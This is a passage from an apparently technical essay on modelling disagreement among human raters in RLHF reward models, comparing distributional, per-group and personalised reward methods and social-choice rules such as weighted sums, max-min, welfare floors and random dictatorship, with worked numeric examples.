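This test separated two labelling instructions, not demographic groups. The two instructions were about equally common in the data and often led to opposite preferences on harmful prompts. A group that supplies 5% of the ratings and differs from everyone else only on certain jokes would be much harder to detect, and the experiment gives no evidence that the method would find it.

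### Why comparisons may not reveal the spread

A win rate of 60% can't determine two means and two spreads on its own. It fits A and B in the example, but it fits equally well if both spreads are 1 and A's mean is 0.35 higher than B's. The 0.01 quantile is higher for B in the first case and for A in the second. Comparisons with other responses narrow the possibilities, but preference datasets often compare each response with only one or a few others. The model then has to estimate the spread from similar responses.

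Some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) proved that multiplying every mean and every spread in the mean-and-variance version by the same positive number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. This rescaling doesn't make risk-averse choices arbitrary, because it changes neither r² nor the order of responses at a given quantile.

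When Fang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on comparisons alone, its predicted spreads correlated strongly with its predicted means. This suggests the model had not properly separated how good a response was from how much people disagreed about it.

Their remedy, from May 2026, is to add labels on single responses. Each label records whether a response clears a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, which amounts to calling it bad, acceptable or good. If q₁ and q₂ are the chances of clearing the two thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, then

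σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σ · z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and 69% of people would put a response above the first and 31% above the second. Then z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so the spread is 2 and the mean is 1, as for response A. Fang and colleagues call these labels "anchors" and train the model on them together with soft-labelled comparisons.

The mathematics is sound, but the experiments on real data took their anchor labels from an existing reward model or from AI judges rather than from people. Each judge gave a response one score, which contains no information about how much people disagree about that response, so the experiments don't show that the method recovers human disagreement.

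The models did improve, perhaps by learning from a better judge. With anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model trained on one of the datasets reached 80% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 73% without anchors and 72% for a Bradley-Terry model. On a benchmark of human preferences, the model scored 58% with or without anchors, and the Bradley-Terry model scored 59%. Choosing answers by a lower quantile also gave better results, but another reward model judged that test.

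To implement the idea properly, a developer could ask several raters to label each response bad, acceptable or good. That would cost more than collecting comparisons alone, and raters may not agree on what "acceptable" means.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models the reliability of a choice as depending on information about the rater instead of on the response. This could suit data in which some raters know the subject better than others, but the developer needs information about the raters and still has to estimate scores and reliability together.

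### Distributions of any shape

The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from a random number and removes noise from it in steps, guided by the prompt and the response, until it arrives at a score. Repeating this 32 times from different starting points gives a sample of scores that isn't restricted to a bell curve or a fixed list of values and can have any number of peaks.

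Wang and colleagues checked whether people's ratings have more than one peak, using a dataset where several people rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. About 28% of the answers had ratings in separate clusters, and 24% had both low and high ratings. With only three to five raters per answer, some of these clusters must be due to chance.

The model's distributions were closer to the human ratings than a single distribution applied to every answer (a distance of 0.80 compared with 1.03). They had more than one peak for 63% of the answers that polarised raters, but also for 38% of the answers on which raters differed by at most one point, so a second peak is weak evidence that raters are divided.

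Wang and colleagues also tested two uses of the spread. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean to penalise spread improved the choice of best answer by less than 0.4 percentage points in every setting. When they set aside the 30% of cases in which the scores overlapped most, accuracy on the remaining helpfulness comparisons rose from 81% to 88%. The spread therefore seems more useful for deciding which answers people should review than for choosing between answers automatically. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise encourage developers to read the responses with the widest spreads before they deploy a model.

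### What a spread leaves out

A wide spread of scores shows that judgements vary, but not who disagrees. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out that if a dataset omits raters' identities, infinitely many mixtures of raters fit the same vote shares. Suppose every comparison among responses A, B and C splits evenly. Half the raters might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that B is nobody's favourite. Or all six possible rankings might be equally common, so that B is the favourite of a third of the raters.

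A spread of scores also doesn't explain why people disagree. When Zhang and colleagues examined divided pairs by hand, the most common cause was the length of the answers, which played a part in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other. Safety played a part in 16% of cases in the first dataset and none in the second. A risk-averse reward model penalises disagreement whatever its cause, so it may favour a bland poem over an unusual one, just as it favours a refusal over instructions for vandalism.

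Some of the spread may come from the model's uncertainty or annotators' carelessness rather than from disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the spread to represent hidden context, which more data cannot remove. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which presents a later categorical model, also treats a wide distribution as a sign that the model lacks confidence. Careless ratings widen the distribution too. Ghafouri and colleagues propose subtracting the variance they add, but a developer can do this only with a record of which ratings came from the same person.

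### Whose objection the quantile counts

The choice of quantile determines how large a group must be before its objection affects the score. Suppose 95% of people would score a joke at 1 and 5% would score it at −3. The 0.01 quantile is −3, so the objectors determine the joke's score. The 0.10 quantile is 1, so they have no effect on it. The score also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, since a bell curve with the same mean and spread would put the two quantiles at about −1.2 and −0.3. Lowering the quantile protects smaller groups, but it also lets a few careless raters determine the result.

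Risk aversion can also hurt the minority it seems to protect. In the college-aid example, seeing the aid information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit and the other 20%, low-income students, better off by 20. If the ordinary answer counts as 0 for everyone, the 0.01 quantile of the aid information is −1, and a risk-averse chatbot leaves it out. If the aid information counts as 0 instead, the ordinary answer is worth 1 to most users and −20 to low-income students. Its 0.01 quantile is then −20, so the chatbot includes the aid information. Every user makes the same choices under both descriptions, so the developer can't use comparisons to determine which answer to treat as the starting point.

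## Training several reward models

A distributional reward model can show that people disagree about a joke and about a political answer, but not whether the same people object to both. To capture such patterns, a developer can train several reward models, each of which scores every response from one consistent point of view. The main designs need different data:

| Design | Training data | Data from a new user |
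|---|---|---|
| One reward model per group | Several choices from each rater, or known groups | None, or the user's group |
| Shared reward functions with personal weights | Several choices from each rater | A few choices |
| A description inferred from past choices | Several choices from each rater | A few choices |
| A calibrated set of reward functions | Several raters per pair of responses | None |

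The first three usually need an identifier that links each person's choices, and many datasets lack one. *PEARL* (2026) notes that Chatbot Arena, which it calls the largest preference dataset, collects anonymous votes without lasting user IDs, so nobody can use it to learn individual preferences.

### One reward model per group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a limit on how well a single reward model can represent raters who disagree. Suppose 80% of raters choose response A 90% of the time, and the other 20% choose it 20% of the time. The best-fitting single model predicts the average, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%, which is 14 points below the majority's rate and 56 points above the minority's.

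This error carries over to the language model, so each group gets a lower reward than it would from a model trained only for that group. The minimum shortfall is larger for small groups with distinctive preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. But when groups want different things, any single language model will fall short for at least one group, so the result doesn't by itself favour their alternative.

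That alternative finds the groups from the choices and then applies the max-min rule:

1. The developer picks the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts all of that rater's choices.
3. It retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle. This is a form of expectation-maximisation.
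4. It trains one language model. Before each update, it calculates the average score that each group's reward model gives to the language model's responses. It then uses reinforcement learning to raise the lowest average, with the usual drift penalty.

In step 2, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities that each reward model gave to a rater's choices. If one model gave three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the product is 0.34. If another gave them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the product is 0.14, so the rater joins the first model's group.

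### How the max-min method performed

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method only on simulated raters. In a small test with film reviews, 80% of the data came from raters who cared about positive sentiment and 20% from raters who cared about brevity. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced positive, short ones. This conflict was easy to resolve because neither group minded what the other wanted.

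A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 simulate raters from pairs of groups with different preferences. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model correctly predicted 72% of the first group's choices and 42% of the second's, which is worse than chance.

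The team then had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table shows how often each trained model won by the standards of the two groups in each pair. In the last row, the first group is the majority.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
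| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The max-min model beat the 10:1 model by 10 to 15 points for the minority without lowering the majority's win rate. However, the max-min reward models seem to have been trained on groups of equal size, which makes the middle row the fairer comparison. In that comparison, the second group gained only 2 to 8 points. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points. The gains all go in the same direction, but their size is very uncertain.

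### Where the groups go wrong

The clustering assigned every simulated rater correctly by the fourth round. Real raters would be harder to sort. If two groups disagree on a fifth of the pairs and each person rates five pairs, about a third of the raters will never see a pair that separates the groups. With 20 pairs each, that share falls to about 1%.

The developer also chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm will return that many even if people's preferences vary smoothly. If a minority doesn't get its own reward model, its preferences are averaged with those of a larger group, and the max-min rule can't protect it.

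Another problem is that the algorithm compares raw scores between groups, even though a reward model's predicted choices depend only on the differences between its scores. Adding 5 to every score from one group's model would make that group look better off, so the algorithm might switch to helping another group. A developer would need to put the scores on a common scale before deciding which group is worst off.

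### Weighting known groups during training

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) use known groups but don't train separate reward models. They add the user's group to the prompt and train the language model with DPO or a similar method, aiming to minimise the average training loss of whichever group has the highest.

The algorithm alternates between multiplying a group's weight by the exponential of its penalty and adjusting the language model with that group's comparisons scaled by the new weight. If two groups start with equal weights and have penalties of 0.9 and 0.4, multiplying the weights by exp(0.9) and exp(0.4) and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 62% and 38%. The algorithm also corrects for group size, so a group with little data isn't at a disadvantage.

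Ramesh and colleagues tested this with Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred response and another answer, chosen at random, as the rejected one. Their method reduced the penalty for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. It gave extra weight to two countries, apparently Egypt and Japan. Weighting countries by amount of data alone would not have singled them out, because both had more data than India or China.

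The survey answers came from real people, but this setup ignores disagreement within each country. It treats an answer that 51% of Egyptians chose the same as one that 99% chose.

Prioritizing the group with the highest penalty can also put too much weight on a group whose members disagree with each other. If they split evenly on every pair, the group's DPO penalty can't fall below ln 2, or 0.69, while a unanimous group's penalty can approach zero. The algorithm would keep raising the divided group's weight even though doing so can't improve the predictions. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing for the worst case may reduce average performance, and they offer a setting that balances worst-case and average performance.

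### Shared reward functions with personal weights

A developer can avoid sorting people into groups by describing each person as a mixture. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn K reward functions that everyone shares, plus a set of weights for each person. Person i's score for a response y is

rᵢ(y) = wᵢ₁ · R₁(y) + wᵢ₂ · R₂(y) + … + wᵢₖ · Rₖ(y)

The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Suppose response A scores 2 on the first function and 0 on the second, while B scores 0.5 and 1. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives A a score of 1.6 and B a score of 0.6, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 73% chance of choosing A. Someone with the opposite weights gives A 0.4 and B 0.9, so the chance of choosing A is 38%.

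Training fits the functions and the weights together. It first averages the penalty over each person's pairs, so people who rated more pairs don't have more influence. For a new person, the developer keeps the functions fixed and fits only that person's weights, which takes far less data than training a whole reward model.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) also represents each person as a mixture, but of ideal points. A model places every response in a space learned from the data, and a person prefers the response closer to their own ideal point, which is a weighted average of a few prototypes shared by everyone.

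The shared functions limit what the weights can express. If the original raters never disagreed about jokes about disability, for example, the functions may not capture such disagreement, and new weights can't add it. This limit matters for *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), which proposes keeping LoRe-style functions for years and fitting only weights for new raters as society's values change. The fitted reward models then vote on candidate answers, much like the jurors in jury learning. Freedman lets weights be negative, so that one person can dislike what another likes. Freedman demonstrated the method with simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose values differed along six dimensions chosen in advance.

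### Inferring a description from a few choices

Variational preference learning replaces the weights with a latent variable, a list of numbers z that the developer never observes and has to infer. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. A language model converts each of a person's past comparisons into numbers.
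2. An encoder, a second network, combines these into a bell curve of plausible values for z. The curve should be narrower when the choices give a clearer picture.
3. A reward model takes a new response and a value of z drawn from the curve, and outputs a score.
4. Training adjusts both networks to predict people's choices, with a penalty that keeps the curves close to a common starting curve.

For a new person, the developer only has to pass a few of their choices through the encoder. Poddar and colleagues also used the width of the curve to select informative questions. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

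They also had trouble comparing scores between people, because the reward model produced very different scales for different values of z. They replaced each response's score with its predicted chance of beating other responses, which is in effect a Borda count for one person. The same step would give the max-min method a common scale from 0 to 1.

The language experiments all used simulated users. In one, the first user always chose the answer with the higher helpfulness rating and the second chose the one with the higher honesty rating. Variational preference learning predicted 75% of their choices, compared with 50% for a single reward model and for distributional preference learning. With four such users, it predicted 61%, compared with 53% for both alternatives. These gaps exaggerate the likely benefit because Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all the users agreed. When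 two users disagree on every pair, a single reward model can't average more than 50%.

### Results on real raters

Bose and colleagues compared these methods on two datasets of real people's choices. In the first, 40 people compared summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers treated half of these people as new raters with 50 choices each. The second, PRISM, has 643 known and 643 new raters. The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly.

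| Method | Reddit, new raters (100 choices per known rater) | Reddit, new raters (150 choices per known rater) | PRISM, known raters | PRISM, new raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 60.0 | 64.3 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| Variational preference learning | 62.1 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 64.9 | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.0 |
| LoRe | 66.2 | 66.7 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

LoRe did best throughout, but on Reddit its lead over a single reward model shrank from 6.2 to 2.4 points when each known rater supplied more choices. This suggests part of the lead came from learning more efficiently from little data rather than from modeling personal differences. With 150 choices, the other two methods did slightly worse than the single model.

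Chen and colleagues found even less benefit in their own test on Reddit summaries. PAL predicted 59.3% of the choices of raters it had seen in training when it used one prototype, which treats all raters alike, and 59.7% when it used five. On images that the researchers had altered with colour filters to create two opposing tastes, PAL reached 95%, compared with 75% for a single reward model. They attribute the small gain on Reddit summaries to the data, because the Reddit project gave raters strict instructions and kept those who agreed with the researchers, which may have removed most of the disagreement.

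LoRe's ten-point lead for new raters on PRISM is much more impressive, but it may be too good to be true. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that personalising a reward model makes sense only if the person has stable preferences. Each new rater supplied fewer than four choices on average, so one careless answer would be about a quarter of the evidence about that person. PRISM also has only one rater per prompt, so the test can't show whether LoRe predicts who will disagree about the same answers, and a person's weights might partly reflect the topics they raised.

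Sharing information between people does seem essential. *EXACT* (2026) tests separate reward models for ten PRISM participants, with about 20 comparisons each. Accuracy was between 50% and 59%, depending on the language model.

The more recent methods mostly refine the idea of shared functions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (November 2026) separates preferences the population shares from those particular to each person, and reports more accurate predictions than LoRe. It uses PRISM and Community Alignment. Community Alignment is the better test because several people often judge the same answers in it. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines shared functions with estimates of uncertainty, which should help when someone has made only a few choices.

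In *P-GenRM* (2026), a language model writes an evaluation based on three of the user's past choices before it scores an answer. This is slower than calculating a score directly, and reinforcement learning requires a very large number of scores.

### Pairwise calibration without groups or identities

Halpern and colleagues proposed pairwise calibration in 2025. It trains a set of reward functions and gives each a weight. For every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher should match the share of raters who prefer that response. The method needs several people's votes on each pair but no record of who cast them.

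Suppose three reward functions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third give A the higher score. The predicted share of raters who prefer A is then 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, or 70%. If the real share is 60%, the squared error is 0.1², or 0.01. The calibration error is the average of these squared errors over all pairs.

A small set can be enough. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen raters and weight them equally, the expected calibration error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 raters, that is 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues proved that a set of roughly this size always exists for a given error. They also proved that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even with one prompt and exact vote shares, so they build an approximate one in stages:

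1. Train the first function to match the raters' vote shares.
2. For each pair, subtract the share that the current set predicts from the real share.
3. Train another function on these errors, so that it concentrates on the pairs the set gets most wrong.
4. Recalculate all the weights, and repeat from step 2.

If 70% of raters prefer A and the first reward function also prefers A, the set predicts that 100% prefer A. That is 30 points too high, so the error pushes the second function toward B. If the second function ends up preferring B, weights of 0.7 on the first function and 0.3 on the second match the vote on that pair.

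Halpern and colleagues tested this on three datasets with human raters and one with scores from AI models. Sets of just two to four functions were better calibrated than the best possible single function that always sides with the majority. Improvement tapered off at about six functions.

That is an easy standard to meet, because a function that always sides with the majority in effect predicts that 100% of annotators will prefer the winning answer. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a 70–30 split exactly, and it loses the minority's view only when training pushes the language model toward the highest-scoring response. With a calibrated set, the developer avoids this by training a separate language model for each reward function. The developer can then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random according to each function's weight.

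Because the votes are anonymous, the functions need not correspond to real groups, and small minorities may be left out. Halpern and colleagues proved that a developer can remove functions that disagree sharply with most raters while keeping the set fairly well calibrated, and they present this as protection against extreme views. But removing a function with a weight of 0.05 changes any predicted share by at most five percentage points, even if that function was the only one representing a 5% minority. A set can therefore be well calibrated without including small groups.

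*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (October 2026) also does not use rater identities. It learns shared directions of preference from anonymous feedback, with the aim of later adapting a model to individual users.

### Varying the strength of preferences instead

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) uses a single language model and doesn't need to group or identify annotators. Ordinary DPO uses one fixed number, β, to set how strongly a difference in scores affects choices. MixDPO learns a distribution for β and averages the predicted probabilities over it. With a score difference of 2, a β of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of choosing the better-scoring response, and a β of 2 gives 98%. If the two values are equally common, the averaged prediction is about 77%.

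The researchers trained models on PRISM and measured how much more probability the models gave to preferred answers than to rejected ones. This margin, averaged equally over demographic subgroups, was larger with MixDPO than with DPO. The evidence comes from real raters, but a larger margin doesn't necessarily mean more correct predictions, because a model can become more confident about pairs it already ranked correctly.

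MixDPO also can't represent opposite preferences. Every value of β is positive, so the model treats everyone as preferring the same response, some strongly and some weakly. In the college-aid example, it could learn that some users care more than others about the aid information, but not that low-income students want it and most other users don't.

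## Choosing the weights that turn many views into one decision

A developer with several reward models may know that one group will enjoy a joke and another will hate it, but the chatbot still has to either tell it or not. Any rule for deciding sets how much influence each group has. Halpern and colleagues note that a single reward model also makes these trade-offs, but without showing how.

One invented example is enough to compare the main rules. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a religion. It can tell a mocking joke (x), tell a gentle one (y) or decline (z). Everyone within a group values the responses alike:

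| Response | Group A (80% of people) | Group B (20% of people) |
|---|---|---|
| x, mocking joke | 10 | 0 |
| y, gentle joke | 8 | 5 |
| z, decline | 0 | 10 |

### Population, equal and inverse weights

The simplest rule is to take a weighted sum of the groups' values. Population weights are proportional to group size, equal weights are the same for every group, and inverse weights are larger for smaller groups.

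| Weights (A, B) | x | y | z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (80%, 20%) | 8.0 | 7.4 | 2.0 | x |
| Equal (50%, 50%) | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | y |
| Inverse (20%, 80%) | 2.0 | 5.6 | 8.0 | z |

If A's weight is w, responses x, y and z score 10w, 5 + 3w and 10 − 10w, respectively. So x wins if w is above 5/7 (about 71%), z wins if it is below 5/13 (about 38%), and y wins in between.

Calculating these thresholds shows how fragile a decision is. Under population weights, the chatbot tells the mocking joke, but it would switch to the gentle one if B turned out to be 29% of users instead of 20%. A developer who guesses the makeup of the users from the rater pool could easily be that far off.

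Population weights count every person equally. Equal weights count each member of B four times as much as each member of A, and inverse weights count them 16 times as much. The result under equal weights also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. If the developer split A into three groups that all valued the responses in the same way, equal weights for the four groups would give A's values 75% of the total, and x would win even though no one's preferences had changed.

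Wu and colleagues' survey predictions were slightly better with equal weights than with population weights. They also tried inverse weights, subtracting each group's population share from 1 and rescaling the results. This gives the weights in the table when there are two groups, but nearly equal weights when there are many. Among 20 groups, one with 20% of the population would get a weight of 4.2% and one with 1% would get 5.2%. Unsurprisingly, equal and inverse weights had almost the same error (0.2869 and 0.2870 with one language model). Population weights gave errors at most 0.008 higher with any of the four models, partly because predictions were less accurate for groups with larger weights. These results concern prediction accuracy and give no reason to think equal weights are fairer.

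### Harsanyi's argument for adding values

The usual argument for a weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three conditions:

- Each person judges a gamble by its expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by their chances.
- Society's ranking of gambles follows the same principle.
- If everyone likes one option at least as much as another, so does society.

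Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that this is still approximately true when the conditions are nearly met.

The max-min rule, which picks the option whose worst-off group does best, violates the condition on society's ranking. It treats x and z as equally bad because each leaves one group with 0, but it prefers a coin flip between them, which gives both groups 5 on average. A society that judged gambles by expected utility couldn't rank the coin flip above both of its outcomes. Someone who thinks the coin flip is fairer could reasonably reject Harsanyi's condition instead of the max-min rule.

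Aouad and colleagues use the theorem, together with a requirement that society treat users symmetrically, to justify training a reward model on the sum of users' utilities. Without that requirement, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so population, equal and inverse weights are all compatible with it. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, point out that the weights it guarantees may have no relation to the distribution of people in the population.

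The theorem also requires people to have the same beliefs, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes, but raters often don't. Two people may both want a chatbot to protect patients but prefer different answers about a vaccine because they disagree about what the vaccine does.

### How the scale of the scores acts as a weight

Suppose B's values were three times as large, at 0, 15 and 30. B's members would rank the responses as before and accept the same gambles between them. But under population weights, x would score 8.0, y 9.4 and z 6.0, so the chatbot would tell the gentle joke. Tripling a group's scale has the same effect as tripling its weight. In this example, x wins if B's original values are multiplied by less than 1.6, y wins between 1.6 and 6.4, and z wins above 6.4.

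In a similar example from Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, tripling one group's utilities turns an option's average gain of 0.4 into an average loss of 0.4. They argue that people's choices can't reveal which scale is right, so whoever does the calculation has to pick one.

A developer who estimates people's utilities from how consistently they choose, then adds those utilities up, gives more influence to consistent raters, whether or not they care more. Gölz and colleagues point out that if one person compared the same responses many times and followed the Bradley-Terry formula, a developer could recover that person's utilities, up to a constant added to all of them. Someone who picks y over x 73% of the time would have a utility gap of 1, and someone who does so 88% of the time would have a gap of 2. But the second person's larger gap may only reflect more careful rating.

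Another option is to give everyone the same range. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) set each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then add the results, so multiplying one group's values by three makes no difference. They derive this rule from axioms, including one that treats people identically. In one version, the best and worst come from the options currently available, and in the other, from everything that could conceivably be available.

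The two versions can give different results in the college-aid example, in which the 80% of users who are well-off lose 1 unit from seeing aid information and the 20% who are low-income gain 20. If the only options are to show the information or leave it out, each group's best option is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0, so the 80% win, as they would in a majority vote. If the range also includes a misleading answer that would cost well-off students 20 units and leave low-income students no worse off than leaving the information out, the well-off students' loss from seeing the aid information shrinks to 0.05, while the low-income students' gain is still 1. Showing the information then wins, with a total gain of 0.20 against a total loss of 0.04.

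I find the wider range more sensible here, because it

 reflects how much each group has at stake. But it also lets a developer change the outcome by deciding which hypothetical answers to include.

### The weights inside the max-min rule

In the joke example, the max-min rule picks y because its lowest value is 5, while x and z each leave one group with 0. Chakraborty and colleagues used this rule to train a model for several groups at once.

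A chatbot can also vary its response from one conversation to the next. If it gives y with probability p and z otherwise, A gets 8p on average and B gets 10 − 5p. These are equal when p is 10/13, which gives each group 80/13, or about 6.15.

No other mixture does better for the worse-off group. With a weight of 5/13 on A and 8/13 on B, responses y and z both score 80/13 and x scores only 50/13, so no mixture can have a weighted average above 80/13. The worse-off group's value is never above that average, so it can't exceed 80/13 either.

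The max-min rule therefore makes the same choice as a weighted sum that gives A 38% of the weight. That weight comes from the values the groups assign to the responses, regardless of the groups' sizes. When B is 20% of the population, each of its members counts as much as 6.4 members of A. If B were 1%, each would count as much as 158 members of A. Such a weighting may be right if a response threatens B, but it is hard to defend for a mild difference in taste.

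Compared with always giving y, the mixture also leaves each member of A worse off by 1.85 and each member of B better off by only 1.15. The groups are equal only on average, because someone who asks for a single joke gets either a gentle joke or a refusal.

### Guaranteeing everyone a minimum

A less drastic option is a welfare floor, a minimum that every person or group must receive. The developer maximises the weighted sum among the outcomes that meet it. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, when people's utilities are linear, this amounts to giving extra weight to the people the floor protects. If w is a person's original weight, U their welfare and η their extra weight, the solution maximises

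Σ (w + η) · U

The extra weight is never negative, and it is zero for anyone whose welfare is above the floor. The max-min rule is the special case in which the floor is set at the highest level that everyone can reach at once.

The table applies floors for B to the joke example, starting from population weights:

| Floor for B | Responses | Value to A | Value to B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
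| None | x | 10 | 0 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 20% x, 80% y | 8.4 | 4 | 7.52 |
| 5 | y | 8 | 5 | 7.40 |
| 6.15 | 77% y, 23% z | 6.15 | 6.15 | 6.15 |

With a floor of 4, B's extra weight is 0.12, which raises its weight from 0.20 to 0.32. A's weight stays at 0.80, which is now exactly 5/7 of the total, the share at which x and y tie. The extra weight is also the amount by which the population average falls for each additional unit guaranteed to B. Above a floor of 5, the chatbot has to start declining requests and the average falls by 1.08 per unit, so a developer might reasonably stop at 5.

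Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a rule that lets people bear a loss if society gains enough from it. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how public-spirited people are, and a change is acceptable if, for everyone who loses by it,

(1 − γ) × personal loss ≤ γ × gain in average welfare

Replacing the gentle joke with the mocking one raises the average by 0.6 but leaves each member of B 5 units worse off. The rule permits this only if γ is at least 0.89. Another of their rules limits how much everyone else can lose to accommodate any one person, so it reduces the relative weight of people whose preferences can be satisfied only at a large loss to others.

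### What floors cost with real raters' preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on the 2,387 Community Alignment raters from their RLHF simulation, who had each given at least 20 responses. They estimated how much each person cared about 15 features of an answer, then calculated that person's welfare under different rules. A welfare of zero meant the person did as well as if the model had chosen between two answers at random.

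Following a randomly drawn rater left some people with welfare below zero, as did ordinary RLHF and maximising average welfare. Floors kept everyone at or above a chosen minimum, but average welfare fell as that minimum approached zero. Most of the decline came from including a small number of people who would otherwise have fallen below the floor, which made everyone else worse off.

These results come from calculations on estimated preferences, not from trained chatbots. The estimates correctly predicted about 75% of choices held back for testing, so some of the people who seemed to be harmed may just have had poorly estimated preferences. The researchers also used two random halves of the data to estimate separately how much each person's inclusion affected every other person, and the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. The study may be right that a few people account for most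 of the harm, but a developer couldn't reliably identify them.

A floor can greatly increase the influence of anyone it protects. A careless rater with strange answers might look like a person with unusual needs and pull the model toward preferences that nobody has. Setting floors for groups would average out many of these errors, but it could leave some members far below the group's minimum.

### Following one person at random

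Random dictatorship is like the lottery that describes anonymous RLHF, except that the person drawn picks a favourite from all the responses. When everyone has the same chance of being drawn, the chatbot in the example tells the mocking joke 80% of the time and declines 20% of the time. A gets 8 on average and B gets 2. Always telling the gentle joke would also give A 8 but would raise B to 5. The lottery never produces this compromise because the gentle joke is nobody's favourite.

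The method does have advantages. It requires no common scale, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, and each group's influence matches its size. A developer also doesn't need a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single model can match the lottery's average effect on everyone, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

They also calculated how much of the highest possible average welfare the lottery loses. The majority margin below is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a choice, so a margin of 0.60 corresponds to a typical split of 80–20.

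| Choices | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss was larger where people were more evenly divided, which is also where a developer is most likely to want a fair compromise. In more extreme versions of the college-aid example, the lottery can lose nearly all the possible gain.

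Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey report a more optimistic result for a closely related rule, which averages how often each group chooses an option. They find that it achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible welfare, however strongly people feel. The two results appear to differ because they use different zero points for welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to random choice, so one person's loss can cancel another's gain. If no response is worth less than zero to anyone, giving each group its favourite some of the time guarantees part of the best possible welfare.

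Random dictatorship also needs better data than pooled comparisons, because different mixtures of raters can produce the same win rates. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proved that no method can implement random dictatorship from win rates alone. In the joke example, the win rates would stay the same if 60% of people ranked the responses x, y, z, 20% ranked them x, z, y, and 20% ranked them y, z, x. But the lottery should then give y 20% of the time and never decline.

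### What a developer must know to use each rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* separates three kinds of comparison: whether one person gains more than another, whether one person is better off than another, and whether a person is above or below a meaningful zero. The rules need different combinations of these:

| Rule | What the developer must know |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | How one group's gains compare with another's, and the weights |
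| Max-min, one response | Which group is worse off under each response |
| Max-min, with mixtures | Which group is worse off, and how gains compare |
| Welfare floor | Where each person's minimum lies, and how gains compare above it |
| Random dictatorship | Each person's favourite, and the chance of drawing each person |

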